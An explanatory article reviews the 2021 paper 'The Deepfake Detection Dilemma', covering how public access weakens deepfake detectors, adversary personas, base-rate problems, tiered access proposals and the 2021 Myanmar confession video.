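# "The Deepfake Detection Dilemma": the 2021 paper on who should have access to deepfake detectors

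## What is the detection dilemma, and how did the paper come about?

Deepfake detectors are tools that judge whether an AI system made a picture, recording or video. The detection dilemma is that the more accessible such a tool becomes, the more easily a forger can evade it. Claire Leibowicz, Sean McGregor and Aviv Ovadya named the problem in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, presented at the 2021 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and asked how the people who build these tools should share them. Leibowicz worked at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with news organisations, researchers and civil society groups. McGregor worked at the XPRIZE Foundation and the company Syntiant, and Ovadya at the Thoughtful Technology Project.

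Suppose that a week before an election, a newsroom receives a video that shows a candidate taking a bribe, and the editor wants a detector to check it within the hour. If the detector is a public website, the forger can use it too, and has had weeks to do so. The forger can upload the fake, see that the site flags it, make slight changes until the site passes it, and only then send it out. When the editor runs the same check, the site passes the fake again. Closing the site to the public would stop the forger from testing the video this way, but it would also shut out every newsroom that lacks the right contacts.

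Young, Vaughan and colleagues raise the same worry in a 2026 Microsoft report, *Media Integrity and Authentication*. One of the weaknesses they list is that attackers can easily trick detectors once the detectors or their strategies become public.

### Detectors, watermarks and metadata

Synthetic media means images, audio, video or text that an AI system has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. Some synthetic media is harmless, such as satire and art, and much deception involves no AI. People who verify media for a living use "shallowfake" and "cheapfake" for a real video that someone has slowed down, trimmed or given a false caption.

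Leibowicz and colleagues use "detector" to mean an artifact detector, which looks for traces that generation or editing has left in the media itself. Some traces are physically implausible, such as teeth that disappear or lines that shift strangely across a face. Their conference poster shows a hat that is part liquid. Other traces are statistical, such as an unnatural pattern in the frequencies of a voice recording. The most common detectors are neural networks, programs that learn to distinguish real from synthetic media using labelled examples of both. They usually return a probability with little explanation.

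Detecting a watermark is easier, because the detector looks for a pattern that was added on purpose. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's SynthID system, in which an encoder adds an invisible pattern to a finished image and a matching decoder later searches for it. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way by late 2025. But the decoder can find only that pattern, so a fake from a generator that adds no watermark comes back unmarked, and the editor learns very little from the result.

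Provenance metadata travels with a file and records where it came from and how people edited it. A cryptographic signature on the record becomes invalid if anyone alters it. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Taking a screenshot loses the metadata, and some social media sites remove it on upload. Young and colleagues stress that even an intact record shows who signed the file, but people must still decide how much to trust the signer about whether the content is true.

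An artifact detector can pass a synthetic item as real (a false negative) or flag a real item as synthetic (a false positive). Changing the score at which the detector flags an item reduces one error but increases the other, so the rate of one means little without the rate of the other. Watermark detectors have the same trade-off. When Gowal and colleagues compared several, they first set each to raise a false alarm on one image in a thousand and then counted the watermarks it missed. The two errors harm different people. A false negative lets a forged speech spread, while a false positive can discredit genuine footage of an atrocity. Leibowicz and colleagues note that groups that document abuses want detectors partly to stop people from dismissing real evidence as fake.

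### From a competition to a paper

The paper grew out of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition to build better detectors. Facebook announced the competition in September 2019 and put the total funding at more than $10 million (Facebook, 2019). On the same day, the Partnership on AI announced a Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity, whose first project was to oversee the competition. The committee built on an earlier expert group co-chaired by Facebook and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video.

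By December 2019 the committee had nine member organisations: three technology companies (Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon), three news organisations (The New York Times, the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada) and three nonprofits (WITNESS, XPRIZE and First Draft, which worked against misinformation). The Partnership on AI described the oversight as independent. That description was generous, because the contest's main funder sat on the committee that governed it, although civil society and the press also had seats.

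According to Leibowicz (2019), in *On AI & Media Integrity*, the committee helped to shape the challenge's scoring, leaderboard, entry requirements and terms of access to the models that contestants submitted. WITNESS (2020) adds that the committee also helped to shape the allocation of the challenge's funds, but formed too late to have any input on the dataset, so the outside experts had no say in which faces and manipulations the detectors learned from.

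The dilemma first appeared in questions about the terms of access. In her December 2019 post, Leibowicz asked how access to the models might help journalists and fact-checkers around the world, and how limits on access might deter people trying to evade detection. By March 2020, these questions had become demands. Introducing the committee's recommendations in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, Leibowicz (2020) called for tools that journalists and civil society could access but adversaries could not. The committee's compromise was to delay the general release of the code. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), trusted parties would get the code immediately under a restricted licence, the research papers would be published openly, and everyone else would wait six to twelve months for the code.

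The contest closed in March 2020 with 2,114 participants. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best entry correctly classified only about 65% of unfamiliar videos.

In May 2020 the Partnership on AI held a series of workshops with around 40 people from journalism, fact-checking, human rights, technology and media forensics. The organisers had set out to plan detection tools, but according to the Partnership on AI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*, they heard that the tools would be of little use without much other support. Journalists worried about manipulations other than face swaps, such as changing the weather in a video of a troop deployment, which also changes when it appears to have been filmed. Participants wanted a reverse video search, a shared database of known fakes, and training. The explanation they found most clearly useful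 was a verified copy of the unmodified original, which a detector cannot supply.

The workshops faced the same obstacle over access as the committee. Frontline groups wanted the platforms' detection methods, but the platforms avoided sharing them widely for fear of attack. One expert guessed that anyone with unlimited access to a detector could, within a day, build a generator that fools it. That guess suggests why the platforms held back.

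WITNESS had been collecting similar requests at meetings in Brazil, sub-Saharan Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. Participants in Brazil asked for tools that were cheap, accessible and explainable. They also complained that they still had no way to check for ordinary shallowfakes, which made deepfake detection seem like a luxury. Participants at the African meeting expected advanced techniques to take a long time to reach grassroots groups or even media outlets.

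### How the authors gathered their input

For the paper, Leibowicz and colleagues consulted ten people. Three worked in research and development at global media organisations, two were machine learning researchers, one managed products at a large technology company, two worked on AI and content policy at large technology companies, and two were experts in human rights and the global threats from synthetic media and misinformation. The authors ran three one-hour workshops, then gave the group three weeks to review the first ideas. The Steering Committee also gave input, and Sam Gregory of WITNESS commented extensively on a draft.

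That comes to at most thirty person-hours of discussion. A consultation of this size can show whether the paper's categories make sense to practitioners, and it can turn up a problem that the three authors had missed. It cannot establish how common any type of forger is, or whether journalists in general would accept restricted tools. The abstract cites input from the "broader, global AI and media integrity community", which is a broad claim to base on ten people, especially as the authors do not report how they chose them, which countries they came from or where they disagreed. Three of the ten worked for large technology companies, which own many of the detectors and would have to share them. The authors list no fact-checker or police investigator.

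This does little to weaken the dilemma itself, which is a claim about how detectors fail that experiments can test. It matters more for the paper's claims about who needs what, for which the larger May workshops and the WITNESS meetings are better evidence.

### Who uses detectors, and who tries to beat them

The authors begin their map of the field with the settings in which people use detectors. The text announces seven of these "detection contexts", but the table that follows has six:

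| Context | Who does the checking | How |
|---|---|---|
| "Nation-shaking" media, which could alter millions of lives | Top media forensics experts | Extremely detailed examination, possibly with custom tools |
| Suspect media | Journalists, open-source investigators, law enforcement | Close human examination, mostly with standard tools |
| Automation-augmented investigations | Disinformation researchers, platforms' threat analysts | Tools pull in many items and people review the results |
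| Flagged content | Platforms and their users | Users report an item and the platform evaluates it automatically |
| Full platform evaluation | Platforms | Automated checks on everything that users post |
| General public evaluation | Everyday people, non-specialist journalists | An app or website gives a non-expert a verdict |

The order runs from least to most exposure, meaning how much outsiders can learn about the detector. A handful of experts can keep a detector secret and use it on a single video that might start a war. A platform may run its detector billions of times, and whenever it visibly labels or removes a post, it gives the poster a hint about what the detector can detect.

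On the other side are the people who make synthetic media. "The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" sorts them into three groups by technical competence. "Novel resource actors" can do original research and build complex systems from scratch. "Common resource actors" rely on models that others have created but can assemble custom tools from them. "Consumer resource actors" use apps and websites to make content and don't build tools.

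A parallel scale ranks actors by their skill at avoiding detection. A "novel anti-detection actor" can invent evasion methods that require serious resources or a researcher's knowledge. A "determined anti-detection actor" can probe a detector and use such methods to build a way past it, and a "consumer anti-detection actor" uses whatever evasion tools are available. These actors need not have bad intentions. An academic who publishes a way to beat a detector, believing that secrecy makes for poor security, also makes that method available to forgers.

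Six fictional characters, or personas, bring the two scales to life. The authors used them to give people from different professions something common to talk about:

- Nation-state Nancy runs technology for a secret military intelligence organisation, with a staff of first-rate researchers, and has to stop platforms and investigators from catching her side's propaganda.
- Propagandist Paul, 65, makes and reshares emotive political content for profit in the 30 online groups he manages, using consumer apps.
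- Researcher Roberta heads a prominent laboratory and publishes ways to circumvent detectors, in the belief that this leads to stronger systems.
- Open Ophelia, a 20-year-old student, wants to put Roberta's code into an open-source video editor so that she can make funny videos.
- Market-manipulator Mike works with an irresponsible hedge fund or a criminal equivalent, and may only need to fool trading algorithms for a fraction of a second.
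- Bully Bob, a teenager, fakes videos of his schoolmates and is content if a fake stays up for a few hours.

Roberta and Ophelia mean no harm, and the authors avoid classing them as adversaries. They are included because of the tools they share. In the short story on the conference poster, Roberta posts a new detector online, a social network adopts it, and the network catches one of Bob's fakes. Ophelia then uses Roberta's detector to improve her art software. Bob makes his next fake with Ophelia's software, and the network misses it, even though he has learned nothing in the meantime.

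In its discussion, "The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" calls Ophelia a "novel resource actor", the top level, but it also says that she does not fully understand the mathematics and builds on Roberta's code, which puts her in the middle. The label matters because Leibowicz and colleagues suggest in the same passage that if academics stopped publishing their best detectors, people like Ophelia could no longer build on them, and Paul and Bob would lose the benefit. That is plausible for somebody who depends on other people's code, but much less so for somebody who can, by definition, build complex systems from scratch. The passage makes the most sense if "novel" is replaced with "common".

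The same looseness affects the example of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. "The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" places the app's makers at the top level, but it also describes the app as chaining together several existing advances, and it defines the middle level as people who assemble tools from other people's models.

### What the authors left out

"The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" covers only artifact detectors, because most detection research concerned them. An investigator can also expose a fake by finding the original footage behind it, knowing that the candidate was abroad that day, or comparing it with film from another angle. The paper also examines how well a detector performs without the human judgement that normally accompanies its use.

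Leibowicz and colleagues considered only false negatives, where a forger wants a fake to pass as real. They did not consider attackers who want a real item to look fake. In one such attack, described by Young and colleagues, the attacker feeds a genuine photograph into an image generator to get a near-copy, then relies on a detector to correctly flag the copy as synthetic, which casts doubt on the original. Leibowicz and colleagues did list tactics that sow doubt as a subject for future work, along with the question of who should get access to detectors. Two of them took up the access question with Stray, Ovadya and colleagues in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (2021), after later workshops with WITNESS.

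"The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" dates its analysis to the end of 2020 and says it will need revision. It also predicts that the contest between forgers and artifact detectors will end one day, when synthetic video no longer carries artifacts. Artifact detectors would then have nothing to find, so it would not matter who had access to them. According to the paper, the technology had not yet reached that point.

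## How does wider access weaken a detector?

A forger benefits from anything that helps predict a detector's output. Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish five levels of exposure that a detector's builder can choose from, ranging from letting anyone download the detector to keeping its existence secret.

### The five levels of exposure

A detector is most exposed when its trained model is shared publicly. Anyone can download the network and its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and privately test media on it as often as they like. Some generators also learn by trying to fool a second network, called a discriminator, that tries to distinguish their output from real media. A public detector can serve as the discriminator, so better detectors also help people build better generators. In a scenario much like the poster's, Researcher Roberta trains a generator that defeats every public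 detector, and Open Ophelia adds it to a free video editor. This time Nation-state Nancy benefits too, by taking Ophelia's code for her government's propaganda teams. Propagandist Paul and Bully Bob could also use the editor but often don't, because they are used to other software. The authors conclude that once a trained detector is public, any determined adversary can hide the artifacts it detects.

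With open access queries, outsiders can't see inside the detector, but they can submit almost unlimited items and see the verdicts. This level includes public checking websites and also social networks that automatically label synthetic posts, because anyone with an account can query the network's detector by posting. A forger is hard to spot among so many users. In the paper's scenario, Nancy's team posts slightly different versions of a fake video until one goes up without a warning label. "The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" predicts that determined adversaries will break any detector they can test repeatedly.

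A public untrained model is a published design without the weights. Outsiders learn how the detector works but cannot run it until they have trained it, which takes data, computing power and engineering skill. Only novel resource actors, the most capable of the paper's three groups, have all of these. When Roberta publishes such a design, Facebook and Nancy each train a secret version on far more data than Roberta has. The two versions make slightly different mistakes, so Facebook may still catch a fake that Nancy's version passes, but she is much more likely to get a fake through than she was before. Withholding the weights also hurts defenders. According to the paper, the same design may work less well when people with fewer resources train it, and that would include most newsrooms.

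A controlled access service runs on its owner's computers and is open only to approved users, perhaps with a fixed number of queries each. Outsiders learn nothing unless an approved user leaks code or a password. The owner can withdraw access later, but not from somebody who has a copy of the model. Of the six personas, only Nancy threatens a detector shared this way. She has stolen a New York Times reporter's password to an imaginary "Google Detector Suite" and uses it to check her next campaign. Google notices the jump in traffic and locks the account. "The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" concludes that trusted parties can share results without greatly weakening the detector. That seems right for Paul and Bob, but less so for Nancy, who gets her answers before the account is locked and might have escaped notice with fewer queries.

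The last level is private use, in which one organisation keeps the detector to itself and lets nobody outside infer its verdicts. In the paper's example, Twitter runs 15 detectors only to estimate how much synthetic media its users post. Roberta then publishes a generator that inserts people into crowds, and all 15 miss its output. Twitter adds a sixteenth detector, which catches only two-thirds of these fakes. Nobody outside Twitter has attacked the detectors or knows they exist, but they still fail on a kind of fake that was missing from their training data.

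### How many tries does a forger need?

To show the danger of open queries, Leibowicz and colleagues take a detector that is 99.9% accurate and say that an adversary can defeat it by testing 1,000 variations of a fake on average. For this to work, "accurate" has to mean that the detector catches 999 of every 1,000 fakes. If each variation independently has a 0.001 chance of passing, the average wait for the first pass is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000 tries. The chance of at least one pass in *n* tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

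| Tries | Chance that at least one version passes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Limiting a forger to 20 queries instead of 1,000 therefore cuts the chance of getting a fake past the detector from 63% to 2%. But a forger with 50 accounts still gets 1,000 tries, so the owner also has to check who is behind each account. A cap also does little to protect a weak detector. If the detector misses 16 fakes in 100, as the best entry in a 2025 competition did, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass.

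These figures are only illustrative, because real tries are not independent. Versions of the same video share most of their traces, so a detector that catches one may catch them all. But a forger who learns from each verdict can do much better than chance, especially if the tool returns a score instead of a yes or no. The number of tries needed could be far above or below 1,000.

### What a defender's response gives away

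Forgers can also learn about a detector from what its owner does with the results. The authors rank responses by the strength of the signal they send:

- The strongest signal is immediate action on an item, such as removing it, labelling it or showing it to fewer people.
- A strong signal still identifies the item, but arrives later or from elsewhere. A platform may delay its action, a newspaper may call the video fake, or someone may use it as evidence against its maker.
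- A weak signal is a delayed response to a user or group that does not reveal which item prompted it.
- There is no signal if the owner only publishes totals, as with Twitter's imaginary dashboard.

Explaining which tool caught the fake, or what it found, gives the forger more information than the verdict alone would. But without an explanation, the public may be less willing to believe the verdict, which is awkward for a newsroom that checked the video to tell people whether it is real.

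A detector can be exposed even when its code is secret. "The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" counts fast automatic action on accounts as open access queries, even if the platform never mentions a detector. The authors conclude that every use makes a detector less likely to work in future, particularly against novel resource actors. Delaying action protects the detector but gives the fake time to do harm. Bob wants only a few hours for his fake to work, and Market-manipulator Mike may need less than a second.

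### Secrecy does not make a detector good

Leibowicz and colleagues use the Deepfake Detection Challenge to show how badly detectors can do when nobody is trying to evade them. Their table compares how two entries did on test clips that Facebook made and on what they call "user data". One entry's accuracy fell from about 83% on Facebook's clips to about 57% on the user data, and its rank fell from 1st to 905th. The eventual winner's accuracy fell from about 82% to about 65%, but its rank rose from 4th to 1st.

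Their claim that the data in the second test came from the platform's real users is not quite right. The organisers, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that the hidden test had 10,000 ten-second clips, of which 5,000 were deepfakes. Half of all the clips came from the internet, and the other half were new clips from Facebook's own footage of paid actors. The 65% is therefore an average over familiar and unfamiliar material.

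The organisers also scored the two halves separately using log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Lower scores are better, and answering "50% likely to be fake" every time scores about 0.69. The winner scored 0.20 on Facebook's clips but 0.66 on the internet videos, barely better than that baseline. With a cut-off at 50%, each wrong verdict adds at least 0.69 to the total, so an average of 0.20 means that at most 29% of the verdicts on Facebook's clips were wrong. Since the winner classified at least 71% of those clips correctly and 65% of all the videos, it classified at most 59% of the internet videos correctly.

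That calculation uses 65% as the accuracy, as Meta did when it announced the results. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) gives the same number as "average precision", which is a different measure. Accuracy seems more likely, because the paper also reports a best average precision of 75% on the internet videos alone, which were the harder half of the test set.

On the internet videos, the best models reached an AUC of 0.734, meaning that they scored a random fake higher than a random real video about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers, Dolhansky and colleagues, were more hopeful about the results and took them as evidence that training on Facebook's clips carries over to real deepfakes. It does to some extent, but a detector that scores the real video higher in about one pair in four is a poor basis for a newsroom's decision. The mistake about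 "user data" doesn't undermine the point made in "The Deepfake Detection Dilemma", and separating the two halves makes that point stronger.

### How good are detectors now?

*Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, by Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, describes a 2025 competition that is the closest recent equivalent to the Challenge. The organisers released no test data, ran every entry offline and allowed each team three submissions a day. The test set combined output from 13 generators with real video from 21 sources, including dashcams, lectures and sports. The best entry correctly labelled 84% of the synthetic videos and 88% of the real ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 86%. One team did well across the test set after training on the output of a single generator, so detectors can now generalise better than the Challenge suggested.

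The organisers then repeated the test after ordinary online processing, such as resizing, compression and added captions. The best entry's balanced accuracy fell to 74%, and it missed 34% of the synthetic videos. No entry worked at false-alarm rates below 1%, which Trapeznikov and colleagues consider a barrier to checking video across the internet.

Older detectors do much worse on new generators. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors on clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. All nine were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. On a newer set of face swaps and animated faces, their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. On clips from seven current video generators, the best reached 0.70 and the other eight were between 0.44 and 0.64. Student volunteers also did poorly, recognising 53% of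 the fakes and 76% of the real clips, though they saw only five seconds without sound.

Much of the problem was old training data. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one current generator, its AUC rose above 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators. Its AUC did not improve on the fourth, and training on a different generator's clips lowered its average AUC. A newsroom that downloads a free detector therefore needs someone who can keep retraining it and who knows which new fakes to use.

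Paying for a closed detector does not reliably solve this. For Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, the researchers gave the same 100 images to five commercial detectors, seven general AI models that accept images, and 24 open-source detectors. They chose difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real. These are the five commercial products, the general model with the best overall score and two of the open detectors:

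| Detector | Type | Fakes caught | Real images passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 84% | 90% | 85% |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 35% | 100% | 49% |
| Hive | Commercial | 30% | 100% | 45% |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 25% | 100% | 41% |
| Gemini | General model | 52% | 95% | 61% |
| ntire2026_deepfake | Open-source | 54% | 81% | 60% |
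| dima806_ai_vs_real | Open-source | 100% | 10% | 81% |

Accuracy alone can mislead. The detector in the last row flagged almost everything, including 19 of the 21 real images, and still scored 81% because most of the images were fake. TruthScan and Hive have the opposite problem. They pass most fakes at the standard cut-off, even though their scores separate real from fake well, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.90. A user who sees the scores could choose a better cut-off, but scores also help a forger more than a plain verdict does.

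Commercial products did best as a group, and most of the open detectors were weak. These results cannot show that secrecy caused the gap, because the companies may have newer training data. Three of the five closed products also missed about two-thirds or more of the fakes. The sample is small, and Deshmukh and colleagues ran each detector only once. A single mistake on a real image changes a detector's score on real images by almost five points, so the order of the leaders could easily change in a larger test.

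None of these comparisons included forgers trying to evade a particular detector. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) found that training detectors to resist deliberate evasion improved their performance on familiar data but could worsen it on unfamiliar data.

### How often is a flag right?

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare enough. Leibowicz and colleagues wrote that there were millions of non-synthetic videos for every synthetic one. The Challenge's organisers used similar figures for deepfakes. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019) gave one in ten million as a possible realistic ratio, and the 2020 dataset paper suggested that the ratio might be below one in a million. These figures were assumed rather than measured.

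Suppose that a detector is right about 99.9% of real videos and 99.9% of fakes. Among a million real videos and one fake, it will probably catch the fake, but it will also flag about 1,000 real videos. Now suppose that one video in ten is synthetic. Out of 1,000 videos, the detector flags nearly all of the 100 synthetic ones and about one of the 900 real ones, so about 99% of its flags are right. The table adds the best entry from the 2025 competition, using its results on unprocessed video:

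| Share of videos that are synthetic | Flags that are right: 99.9% detector | Flags that are right: best 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 0.0007% |
| One in ten | 99% | 44% |
| One in two | 99.9% | 88% |

For synthetic video in general, one in ten is now a much closer estimate than one in a million. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that people will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026, though it does not count how many they post. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company Kapwing examined 10,742 TikTok videos and classed 59% of those shown to new accounts as AI-generated junk, about three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. The videos an algorithm shows to new accounts are not a fair sample of uploads, so the AI-generated share of uploads could be much lower. *Drowning in AI Slop*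 (2026) found that newer posts were more likely to carry an AI label, though better labelling may explain part of the rise. That study collected its 10,722 posts by keyword, so it cannot give an overall share.

The base-rate problem has therefore changed. If one in ten videos is synthetic, a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be very useful, but the best 2025 entry wrongly flagged 12% of real videos, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. A correct flag is also less informative than it was in 2020, because so much synthetic video is now harmless or just low-quality. Deepfakes that impersonate real people to deceive are presumably a small part of the total, and an artifact detector cannot distinguish them from harmless AI-generated videos.

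A detector's flag is more likely to be right when an editor checks a suspicious video than when a platform checks every video, because suspicious videos are more likely to be fake. If half of the videos an editor checks are synthetic, 88% of the best 2025 entry's flags would be right, but about 15% of the videos it didn't flag would still be synthetic.

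## Who should get access, and who should decide?

An editor with an imperfect detector will sometimes need a second opinion from someone with a better one. Leibowicz and colleagues base most of their proposals on that need. They would limit the strongest detectors to a small group, give weaker ones to many more people, and let anyone with a weak detector refer important cases to that group.

### Neither open nor secret

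"The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" calls its aim "goldilocks exposure", meaning that developers should share detectors neither too widely nor too narrowly. Secrecy helps against forgers up to a point, but if developers share too little, fewer researchers take an interest in detection, most defenders never get the latest advances, and hardly anyone keeps pace with new generators. The paper doesn't explain how to find the right balance. It does note that researchers already share some datasets privately, and suggests that they could share detectors in a similar way with closer monitoring.

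Since each use of a detector can teach a forger something, the authors want defenders to use the best ones sparingly. They would reserve them for media that could alter millions of lives, for studying broad groups, and for overall statistics. Most other users would get access in tiers:

1. A small number of trusted organisations that build and run detectors share the most powerful trained models.
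2. Civil society hubs get weaker versions as an online service, with monitoring and a cap on queries. The paper's example of a hub is First Draft, the nonprofit that sat on the Steering Committee.
3. Each hub vets people in its network, then gives them access and the funding they need to use it.
4. If an item could do enough harm, users escalate it, meaning that they send it up a "trust chain" to better and better detectors.

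Potential harm, not the weak detector's verdict, determines whether a video is escalated. The editor with the bribery video could therefore escalate it even if the hub's detector had passed it. This is essential because a competent forger will have tested the video on whatever tool is easiest to reach. The stronger detector must also make different mistakes from the hub's. If the hub's version is just a cut-down copy of the stronger one, a fake that fools the copy may well fool both.

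"The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" proposes that hubs share logins as widely as possible, to avoid becoming gatekeepers, but also that they vet people carefully or lose access themselves. Most hubs would probably refuse too many people, because admitting one careless user could cut off a hub's whole network, while turning away a deserving freelancer would do the hub little harm.

Leibowicz and colleagues also propose forensic service providers, which would have powerful tools of their own and support news organisations that lack them. These could be new organisations or extra programmes at the hubs. Either way they would probably need outside funding, since poor newsrooms can't pay for them, and they would have to train people as well as give them tools. (A separate proposal, to have generators mark their output at the source, would leave less for artifact detectors to do.)

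Without that money, restricted access could work tolerably in rich countries and leave poorer ones with almost nothing. "The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" concedes that some people would still prefer this to detectors that are useless everywhere, which is a plausible result of having no restrictions. It rejects this inequality as a goal and calls for fair access across countries, but leaves for later work who should get access, what sort of access they should get, and how to choose them. It doubts that governments could impose an answer, because they failed to restrict the spread of strong encryption software.

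### What the 2021 consultations added

In early 2021 WITNESS and the Partnership on AI put the three questions to focus groups of 12 to 15 people. The participants were journalists, fact-checkers, activists and community leaders who had attended the earlier WITNESS meetings on Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa. They wanted access for people who check facts every day, for leaders their societies trust, and for community groups under attack. They suggested that existing networks such as the International Fact-Checking Network or Abraji, the Brazilian association of investigative journalists, could act as intermediaries.

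Many participants leaned towards controlled access through an intermediary. The organisers had presented that as the default, however, so this support is weaker evidence of what participants wanted than it looks. Their requests to add open tools to the default, and to provide training for everyone, with deeper training for the intermediaries, are better evidence.

Later that year, roughly 50 organisations from civil society, academia and industry attended a workshop on principles for releasing detectors. In an article that September, Stray and colleagues set out six levels of access. Most of them have a counterpart among the paper's five levels of exposure:

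| Level in the September article | What the user gets | Closest level in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Complete access | Source code, training data and a working program | Public trained model |
| Software to run | A program such as a downloadable app | Public trained model |
| Open service | A website where anyone can upload items | Open access queries |
| Secured service | An account on a closely guarded server, for vetted users | Controlled access service |
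| Detection on demand | An answer from an allied group that has a detector | None |
| Developer access only | Nothing | Private use |

Stray and colleagues' list omits the paper's public untrained model, a published design without the weights. It also separates what a user receives from who receives it, which the paper had combined. At the paper's top level, everybody can download the detector, but under the new list a developer could give a downloadable app to vetted newsrooms only. Stray and colleagues also consider what would happen if it leaked. The app alone would let a forger test fakes without limit, while the source code and training data would also reveal which kinds of fake the developers had left out.

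Detection on demand is the most useful addition because it treats escalation as a level of access alongside the others. The person asking gets a result without using the detector directly, so a newsroom needs no forensic skills. A forger posing as a small newspaper might get a few answers this way, but hardly the hundreds that repeated testing can require, because somebody has to handle each request.

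Stray and colleagues also point out that technology companies mostly build detectors and civil society mostly uses them, so the people who need the tools seldom have the power to set the terms. They don't propose who should set them. They call the question complex and global, and say that more workshops would follow. They also argue that the hubs would be worth building even if deepfake detectors stopped working, because the same networks could help with new kinds of harassment or disinformation.

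### Who watches the gatekeepers?

The focus groups wanted open tools partly because they supported free software and disliked depending on commercial products, and partly because of their experience with intermediaries. WITNESS reports that participants warned against assuming that a country's dominant media companies are trusted there, or overlooking those companies' ties to government and business. A community group that has fallen out with the local hub would have nowhere else to get help with detection.

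Vetting can exclude people even when those doing it mean no harm. Northwestern University's *Deepfake-Detection System Is Now Live* (2024) announced a free service for checking audio, images and video, but only for verified journalists who register with an email address from a verified news organisation. The check is easy and sensible, but a freelancer or a villager who films a massacre will probably fail it.

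One reply is that restrictions can be temporary. In Snopes' *Researchers Are Preparing for the Coming Wave of Deepfake Propaganda* (2020), a team working on a detector said everyone should ideally have one, but researchers first had to improve the tools and protect them against hackers. Until then, the team chose to work with journalists. This reply depends on detectors eventually withstanding attack, but Leibowicz and colleagues expect forgers to keep adapting as long as synthetic media has artifacts.

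Another reply is to offer both kinds of tool, as the participants asked. Everyone could use an open detector, and a restricted one would be kept for serious cases. But the most vulnerable people would then rely on the detector that forgers find easiest to beat. For them, the open tool is worth having only if they can also escalate cases, preferably to more than one organisation, including at least one outside their own country.

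### Does secrecy hide flaws?

Many people in computer security distrust "security through obscurity", meaning protection that depends on keeping its workings secret. On this view, publishing a detector lets friendly experts find its flaws before enemies do. Leibowicz and colleagues answer that this ignores the history of fraud prevention, which has often needed a period of obscurity to succeed. They give no example, but a bank with a new rule for spotting stolen cards, for instance, will catch more thieves before thieves learn the rule than afterwards.

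The comparison with encryption also supports the paper's position. Cryptographers can publish a cipher because its security depends on a secret key, which users can easily replace. A detector's closest equivalent to a key is its weights, and replacing those requires retraining. Still, a "period" of obscurity helps only if the detector's owner uses the time to prepare the next version.

The objection is stronger when the flaw harms users instead of helping forgers. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), WITNESS's proposed checklist for judging detectors, reports that experts who examined the training data of popular detectors found mostly white faces. Those detectors were more likely to label videos of people who aren't white as fake. The experts could not have made this check if the data had been secret.

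As a compromise, the paper recommends that developers publish what a detector is for, what kinds of media it was trained on and where it fails, but withhold its source code and the specific manipulation patterns it looks for. It also recommends that outside teams from different regions test each tool. This approach seems about right. Outsiders can measure error rates without the code, as the VendorBench-100 comparison of closed commercial products showed, but they need permission to run enough tests.

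### The Myanmar confession

In March 2021, a month after Myanmar's military seized power, a video appeared in which Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of the Yangon region, said he had given gold and cash to Aung San Suu Kyi, the deposed civilian leader. His face and voice seemed unnatural, and many people in Myanmar suspected a deepfake. Amateur investigators ran the video through an online detector, which rated it more than 90% likely to be fake.

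The video probably wasn't a deepfake. In Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?*, experts judged a forced confession more likely. Sam Gregory of WITNESS attributed the small visual flaws to compression, and the speaker's unnatural manner could have come from stress and reading off cards. The people who ran the video through a detector had no way to know that compression can mislead it, and no expert to ask. A detector's score is the probability that a video is fake only if the detector was trained on similar material and its scores match how often it is right, but their "90%" looked like that probability regardless.

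WITNESS concluded that open tools without support are more dangerous than useful. The Myanmar case shows that an open detector can do harm even when no forger has attacked it, but it is a poor argument for secrecy. A newsroom with exclusive access to the same detector would have got the same score, and might have trusted it more. People in Myanmar lacked someone to interpret the result. Local gatekeepers would not have helped much either, since few people would have trusted a hub with ties to the military to decide who could check a video that supported the military's case.

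Even a perfect detector could have shown only that the footage was real, not that the man was speaking freely or telling the truth.

### Escalation in practice

After the Myanmar case, WITNESS called for a standing group of forensic experts, and in March 2023 it launched one, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups send in suspicious items, and experts analyse them with tools the senders can't get. This is detection on demand, the fifth level on the September 2021 list.

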